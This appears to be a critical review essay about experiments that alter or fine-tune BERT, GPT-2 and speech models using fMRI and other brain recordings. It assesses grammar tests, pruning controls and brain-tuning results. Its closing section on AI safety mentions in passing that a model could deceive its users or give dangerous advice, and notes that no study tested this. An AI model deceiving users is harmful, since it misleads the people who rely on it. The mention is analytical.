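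Changing the attention in layer 1, 2 or 6 had little effect on BERT's average grammar scores. With layer 6 changed, BERT scored slightly higher than the original on one average and slightly lower on the other. Changing layer 1 or 2 had the opposite effect on each average.

Layers 4 and 5 are a bigger problem, because altering either one lowered the mean by more than 3 points, compared with 2.3 for the control. For reflexives across a relative clause, accuracy fell from 80% to 68% and 66%, respectively. Toneva and Wehbe put the results for layers 3 to 5 in the supplement and called their performance "similar" to that of layers 1, 2 and 6, but this description is hard to accept for layers 4 and 5.

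Uniform attention improved brain prediction in all six shallow layers, yet in two of them it harmed grammar more than it did in layer 11, the control, which was chosen because uniform attention had harmed its brain prediction most. This seriously weakens the proposed link between brain prediction and grammar, since knowing that a change had improved a layer's brain score would not have shown whether it would improve BERT's grammar. With only one control, it is hard to say how unusual layer 11 is. The paper gives no grammar scores for layers 7 to 10 or for layer 12, where uniform attention did not harm brain prediction. Scores for all 12 layers would have shown whether its effects on brain prediction and grammar rise and fall together.

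The results still support a narrower finding, that removing the learned attention from some shallow layers does not make BERT worse at grammar on average, and makes it better at particular constructions. Some of these gains are large. With layer 2 altered, the error rate for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase fell from 15% to 7%, over 19,440 sentence pairs. But Toneva and Wehbe did not explain in advance why that construction should benefit.

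A more brain-like model wouldn't necessarily score higher on these tests. Inside an object relative clause with "that", people chose correctly 78% of the time and the original BERT 95%. Altering layer 1 raised BERT's score to 97%, which is further from human performance. Marvin and Linzen suggested comparing errors, because a model that makes the same mistakes as people may be using similar representations. That comparison would have tested more directly whether the alteration made BERT process language more like people do.

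### What the reviewers doubted

The area chair at NeurIPS questioned whether it was fair to claim an improvement to BERT based on "a very esoteric task", and suggested using the standard tasks from BERT's original evaluation. Reviewer 2 also wanted the paper to distinguish these diagnostic tests from practical tasks such as judging a text's sentiment. Reviewer 1 liked the observations but thought the paper would be stronger with more tests of what removing attention does.

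The grammar tests are an odd way to judge whether a model is better. Goldberg found that BERT-Large, which has twice as many layers as the base model, often did worse on them. Its mean over the 13 tests, calculated as above, is 87.7%, which is 0.8 points below the base model's. None of the shallow alterations raised the base model's mean by that much.

Reviewer 3 doubted that the differences from the original model were real, citing small samples and multiple testing. The published paper corrects for multiple testing, and most of the tests have thousands of sentence pairs. But those pairs come from templates that combine the same short lists of nouns and verbs in every possible way. If the alteration shifts BERT's preference for one form of one verb, it can change thousands of answers. Toneva and Wehbe used a paired t-test, which treats the pairs as independent and so probably overstates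 how certain the differences are.

The small vocabulary also limits how well the scores measure grammatical ability in general. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) argues that tests built on a few hand-chosen verbs misrepresent how well models generalise, and finds that models still struggle with agreement for unlikely verbs.

Reviewer 3 also called changing BERT after training "somewhat of a hack" and wanted it retrained with the new design. The layers above the altered one had learned to work with the output of ordinary attention. With retraining, they might make better use of the averages or compensate for the change so thoroughly that the gains vanished. Without retraining, the experiment can show which parts a trained BERT doesn't need, but not that uniform attention is a better way to build one.

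### The same change without brain data

Reviewer 3's last objection was that some other signal, such as performance on a syntactic task, could equally well have suggested the change. Work from the same year supports this. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) disabled attention heads in the base version of BERT without using any brain data. To disable a head, they gave every word a constant weight of $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the input, so each word in a three-word input gets one third, as in the example above. They left the learned value matrix in place, so their change was milder than Toneva and Wehbe's.

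Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT further on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, then disabled parts of it. On every task, disabling some attention heads improved BERT's score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points on two other tasks. They concluded that BERT has far more parameters than it needs.

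These experiments are close to what the area chair had asked for, and they give some support to the idea that BERT's first layer can work without its learned attention. But the gains call for similar caution, because Kovaleva and colleagues tried all 144 heads and reported the best results on the same data they used to compare the heads, and RTE was the smallest of their seven datasets.

Small gains from removing learned attention are not rare. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained networks one at a time. In the encoder of a translation model, only 8 of 96 removals significantly changed the translation score, and half of those raised it. Such an improvement therefore doesn't need an explanation that involves the brain.

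Shallow layers may also tolerate uniform attention for a reason unrelated to the brain. Where the attention weights are already close to equal, making them exactly equal should change little. Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that the shallow layers of large language models spread their attention mostly evenly over the whole input. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, sorted the 384 heads of BERT-Large by their attention patterns and found that the heads with broad attention were mainly in the early layers.

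When Guan and colleagues made all the broad heads uniform, about a quarter of the total, accuracy on a question-answering test still fell from 82.85% to 74.68%. Deleting the same heads reduced it only to 79.92%. When they made the heads that concentrate on neighbouring words uniform, accuracy fell to 1.27%. Such heads occur in almost every layer, so altering an entire shallow layer probably disables some of them. That might be why layers 4 and 5 did so badly on the grammar tests, but this is a guess.

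The best defense of Toneva and Wehbe is that they used brain recordings to choose which layers to change, then evaluated those changes on an unrelated set of tests. Kovaleva and colleagues had to try the heads and layers on each task to find out which ones to disable. The recordings suggested that uniform attention would work well in the first six layers and worst in layer 11. Four of the six had a higher grammar mean than layer 11, three of them by 2 points or more, but layers 4 and 5 did not. A partly correct prediction about verb agreement from brain recordings is more interesting than a gain found by trial and error. However, someone who knew only that attention in shallow layers tends to be broad might have made much the same prediction.

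No published study appears to have replicated either half of the experiment. Lamprou and colleagues repeated only the comparison of layers and context lengths. Researchers still cite the 2019 result as evidence that closer brain alignment can improve a model. The grammar half would be easy to repeat on all 12 layers, since it needs only the pretrained model and the test sentences, both public.

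## Later attempts to improve models with brain recordings

In the 2019 attention experiment, Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings only to choose which layers of BERT to alter. Researchers can test more directly whether closer brain alignment improves language understanding by training a model on the recordings themselves, which they now call brain-tuning, and then giving it language tests. Toneva and Wehbe tried this with Dan Schwartz the same year, and much of the work since has come from their own research groups.

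### BERT and the Harry Potter recordings

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) gave BERT the 20 words that preceded each fMRI image and added a linear layer that predicted the image from BERT's summary of those words. An ordinary encoding model adjusts only the linear layer, but Schwartz and colleagues then adjusted BERT's own weights too, so that its representations changed to fit the recordings.

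The tuned model predicted unseen recordings better than the original BERT, especially in language regions. The researchers also tuned BERT on one participant's recordings and fitted only a new linear layer for each of the others. This model predicted the others' recordings better than the original BERT, so some of what it learned applied to more than one person. Adding MEG data helped for some participants but not others.

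Tuning BERT on brain recordings hardly changed its language ability. Schwartz and colleagues ran two of their tuned models on the GLUE language tests and compared 13 scores with those of the original. One model improved on 11 of them and the other on 9, mostly by less than a point. The largest gain, from 61.0% to 65.4%, was on RTE, the small dataset on which Kovaleva and colleagues had raised BERT's score without any brain data. Schwartz and colleagues took the original BERT's scores from a public code repository instead of running the tests on it themselves, so small differences in training could explain much of the gap. They claimed only that tuning did not harm BERT's language ability.

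### Speech models

*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) reported clearer gains with speech models, which take in audio instead of text. Earlier work had found that these models predict activity in the brain's language regions mostly because they track the sounds of speech, so there was more room to improve how they handle meaning.

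The three models were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters. The recordings came from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For each stretch of audio, Moussa and colleagues averaged the model's outputs into one vector $\bar{o}$ and multiplied it by a matrix $W$ to predict the activity $r$ of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels. Training then reduced the squared error

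$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r - W\bar{o} \rVert_2^2$$

by adjusting both $W$ and the model's transformer layers. They trained a separate version for each participant.

Extra training of any kind might improve a model, so they also trained versions on other targets. They used only Wav2vec2.0 for the controls with audio alone and with text models.

| Training target | Brain prediction and task scores |
|---|---|
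| fMRI from the wrong parts of the stories | worse brain prediction than the untouched model, and generally worse task scores |
| The same audio, with the model's original training objective | task scores about the same as the untouched model's |
| Representations from a larger speech model | worse brain prediction, but equal or better task scores |
| Representations from GPT-2 or Llama 2, which learned from text | better scores on two tasks, with Llama 2 slightly ahead of brain-tuning on both |

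Brain-tuning raised alignment with the language regions by about 30% in Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but brought no significant gain in Whisper. It also improved scores on five of the six tasks:

- transcribing speech
- choosing which of 46 actions a spoken command calls for
- recognising one of 35 spoken words
- listing which of 39 speech sounds a clip contains
- telling which of three types of sentence in a speech collection a clip comes from

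On the remaining task, recognising emotions, one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The gains shrank when Moussa and colleagues used larger models or fewer recordings.

The shuffled control is convincing evidence that the match between audio and recordings matters, but the claim about "semantic understanding" has weaker support. The largest gains were on speech sounds and sentence types, and neither task requires understanding what a sentence means. Moussa and colleagues classify both as benefiting from semantics because training on text models also improved performance on them. The spoken commands are a better test of meaning, but the paper cites earlier evidence that speech models handle even these by sound. A comparison of distances between words supports the claim more directly. In the late layers of the tuned models, a word such as "divine" moved closer to words with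 related meanings, such as "god", relative to similar-sounding words, such as "divide".

The results also fit the 2019 hypothesis only loosely. Whisper's task scores rose substantially although its alignment with the language regions did not, and training on a larger speech model lowered brain alignment without lowering task scores. Moussa and colleagues could reply that the kind of alignment matters more than the amount, since in all three models brain-tuning made predictions in the language regions depend less on simple sound features. But Llama 2's success on the two most improved tasks means a text model can supply the same benefit without brain recordings.

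### More people and other recordings

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained a single model on brain recordings from three people, each of whom had listened to about 16 hours of stories. They then fitted encoding models for people not included in the training. The tuned model needed about a fifth of a new person's data to match the untuned model's best score, while a model tuned on one person needed about two fifths. With all the data, the three-person model's alignment was up to 50% higher than the untuned model's. It also improved predictions for 16 people in another dataset who had listened to a different story.

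This is a useful saving for neuroscientists, who pay for scanner time. The language results were more modest. Scores on the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks rose with more recordings, but only until they matched those of a model trained on Llama 2's representations, even though that model always predicted the brain less well.

Brain-tuning also changes which layers of a model best encode different kinds of information. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) compared the layers of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT before and after tuning. Before tuning, the upper-middle layers best predicted the language regions, much as the middle layers do in text models. After tuning, the late layers predicted these regions best and also became the best at the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks. The early layers remained best at simple acoustic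 features. Recognition of single words stayed about the same, although the first brain-tuning paper had reported a gain.

Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, tested whether models tuned on fMRI learn about the brain or only about the scanner. They tuned a separate copy of a speech model on each of three people's fMRI data, then used the copies to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of nine patients' brains. The patients had listened to a podcast that was not in the training data. The tuned copies predicted these recordings better than the original model did, even for changes too fast for fMRI to measure, which quirks of the scanner could hardly explain. The improvement was small, with the power of the prediction error falling by 1.16% for slow changes and 0.60% for faster ones. They tested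 only brain prediction, not language tasks.

Wehbe returned to text models in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning of Language Models Leads to More Powerful and Generalizable Models* (2025), a conference poster with Bilgin, St-Laurent and colleagues. They tuned GPT-2 on fMRI recordings of six people watching six seasons of the television series *Friends*, holding back the third season for testing. The tuned model predicted the unseen recordings better than an ordinary encoding model did. It was still improving at 20 hours of data, whereas the ordinary model levelled off at 10.

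But when Bilgin and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to predict brain recordings, it became bad at predicting the next word. They had to train it on both tasks to prevent this. They take the conflict as a sign that recordings contain partly different information from text, and that combining the two might be worthwhile. Noise in the recordings could also make a model lose some of what it had learned about language. The poster reports no language test that would distinguish between these explanations.

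### Training models to predict the brain badly

If brain alignment helps a model with language, reducing that alignment should make the model worse at it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting words. They used the Harry Potter recordings and a second dataset of recordings from six people reading 11 stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*.

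They attached two output layers, or heads, to each model. One predicted words and the other predicted fMRI activity in the language regions. The total loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is the usual word-prediction error. The brain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$ is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged over voxels, so it is low when the predictions are good. Squaring matters because a strong negative correlation reveals as much about the brain as a strong positive one.

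Training normally works out how each weight affects the loss and then changes the weight to reduce it. Merlin and Toneva placed a gradient reversal layer between the model and the brain head. This layer passes representations through unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back. If $\phi$ stands for the brain head's weights, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\eta$ for the step size, a simplified training step is

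$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - 10\,\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(0.1\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}}{\partial \theta} - 10\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The head gets better at predicting brain activity while the model's representations become less useful for predicting it. Suppose one number in a representation is high for verbs, and a voxel is more active when people read verbs. The head learns to predict the voxel from that number. The reversed correction then changes the model until the number no longer separates verbs from other words. If another number still separates them, the head switches to it and the process repeats. The word-prediction loss limits the damage by penalising changes that make the model worse at predicting text.

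As a control, Merlin and Toneva repeated the procedure with the fMRI images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. The resulting "brain-preserving" models went through the same kind of training but still predicted the brain recordings well. The comparison included only participants whose misaligned model predicted the recordings significantly worse than the brain-preserving model did, but predicted words about equally well. For BERT on the Harry Potter data, six of the eight participants met both conditions.

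The language tests came from Holmes, a benchmark that covers syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse. Each of its more than 200 datasets tests whether a small classifier can predict a property from the model's representations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contains a negation. Merlin and Toneva ran each test six times with different random seeds and counted a model as better only if its advantage was statistically significant.

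Averaged over all models and recordings, the brain-preserving versions won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. The results for individual models and recordings were less consistent. The last column compares a third version tuned to predict the brain better with the model before any of this training.

| Model and recordings | Did misalignment reduce wins overall? | Subfields with a significant loss | Did brain-tuning beat the untouched model overall? |
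|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | yes | all five | no significant win reported |
| BERT, Moth | yes | syntax, semantics | yes |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | not quite significant (p = 0.055) | none | no significant win reported |
| GPT-2, Moth | inconsistent | none | yes |
| Llama, Harry Potter | yes | syntax, semantics | yes |
| Llama, Moth | yes | syntax, morphology | yes |

The test of GPT-2 on the Moth data is weak because the procedure significantly reduced brain prediction for only three participants. Merlin and Toneva also stress the losses in syntax and semantics, but none of the five subfields showed a significant difference when they averaged over all six combinations. They write in their abstract that misalignment "substantially impairs" performance, but a count of wins can't establish this because it doesn't measure how much better one model is than another.

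They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. The experiment does not establish this, because gradient reversal removes whatever helps to predict the brain, and much of that is ordinary linguistic information, such as the simple features that Feghhi and colleagues tested. Holmes includes tests for sentence length, part of speech and the words a sentence contains. A model that has lost such information will do worse on those tests even if brain recordings add nothing that text lacks. The harm therefore shows only that brain prediction and language tests draw on overlapping information.

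The shuffled control is inconclusive because it matches the procedure but not the amount of information removed. Shuffled images have little consistent relation to the text, so the brain head learns little and the reversed correction erases little. A stronger control would use the same method to erase another signal that is equally predictable from text, such as another model's representations, and test whether that did as much harm.

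Brain-tuning is the better test of whether recordings add anything. Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuned models beat the brain-preserving ones in every setting, but the brain-preserving models had gone through gradient reversal, which may have damaged them. The untouched models are a fairer comparison. Merlin and Toneva say the untouched models remained stronger than the brain-tuned ones in some settings, which they don't name in the main text. These are most likely BERT and GPT-2 on the Harry Potter data, where they report no overall advantage for brain-tuning. BERT with Harry Potter is also the pairing closest to the 2019 experiment.

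The brain-tuned models were also trained to predict the words of the stories, which could explain even the four cases where they outperformed untuned models. Tuning a model on shuffled recordings without gradient reversal, as Moussa and colleagues did with speech models, would show how much of the gain came from the recordings.

### Hopes for AI safety and medicine

Some researchers hope that brain data could make AI systems safer as well as more capable. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that developers mostly train AI on what people write, choose or do, which may not reveal how they reached a decision. A system can copy the behaviour through a shortcut and then fail in an unfamiliar situation. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could supply information about the decision process, especially for things that people find hard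 to label or explain, such as moral judgements, intentions and trust.

Mineault and colleagues cite the speech-model results as promising, but say that no one had yet clearly demonstrated a use of brain data directly relevant to AI safety. They also say that recordings must either capture something that behaviour cannot or provide more information for the money. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second. In the studies they surveyed, researchers extracted at most about 7 bits per second from fMRI and about 13 from electrodes implanted in the brain. Because human brains are not a safe model in every respect, Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selected traits, such as the capacity for cooperation.

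The one attempt they cite on moral decisions brought no consistent improvement. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained BERT and three related models on fMRI from people judging whether actions were wrong, then tested the models on commonsense moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark. Compared with training on ETHICS alone, adding the recordings raised mean accuracy from 59.2% to 62.0% for BERT-large but lowered it from 64.1% to 52.9% for DeBERTa, with wide variation between runs in both cases.

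Brain prediction did not improve significantly either. DeBERTa's correlation with the recordings was 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data. Because the models did not become more aligned with the brain, the experiment couldn't test whether closer alignment improves moral judgement. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there was too little data, and recommend recording a few people for tens or hundreds of hours each.

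No later study appears to have shown that training on brain recordings makes language models safer. Merlin and Toneva mention safety as a reason for interest in brain-aligned models, but their experiments measure linguistic competence. A model that accurately predicts activity in the brain's language regions could still give dangerous advice or deceive its users, and none of the brain-tuning studies tested for either.

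Wehbe's stated aims now centre on the brain and medicine. In *Bridging cognitive neuroscience and AI*, a 2026 interview by Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science, Wehbe, who had just moved there from Carnegie Mellon, described wanting to know how people make meaning from what they see, hear and read at the same time. One of Wehbe's ideas is a "brain foundation model", trained on recordings from many people doing many tasks, that doctors could adapt to a patient who can't spend long in a scanner. Moussa and Toneva's speech model similarly needed less data from each new person. Wehbe also hopes to help devices that turn brain signals into speech take account of context, and to map how a stroke changes the way a person's brain represents information.
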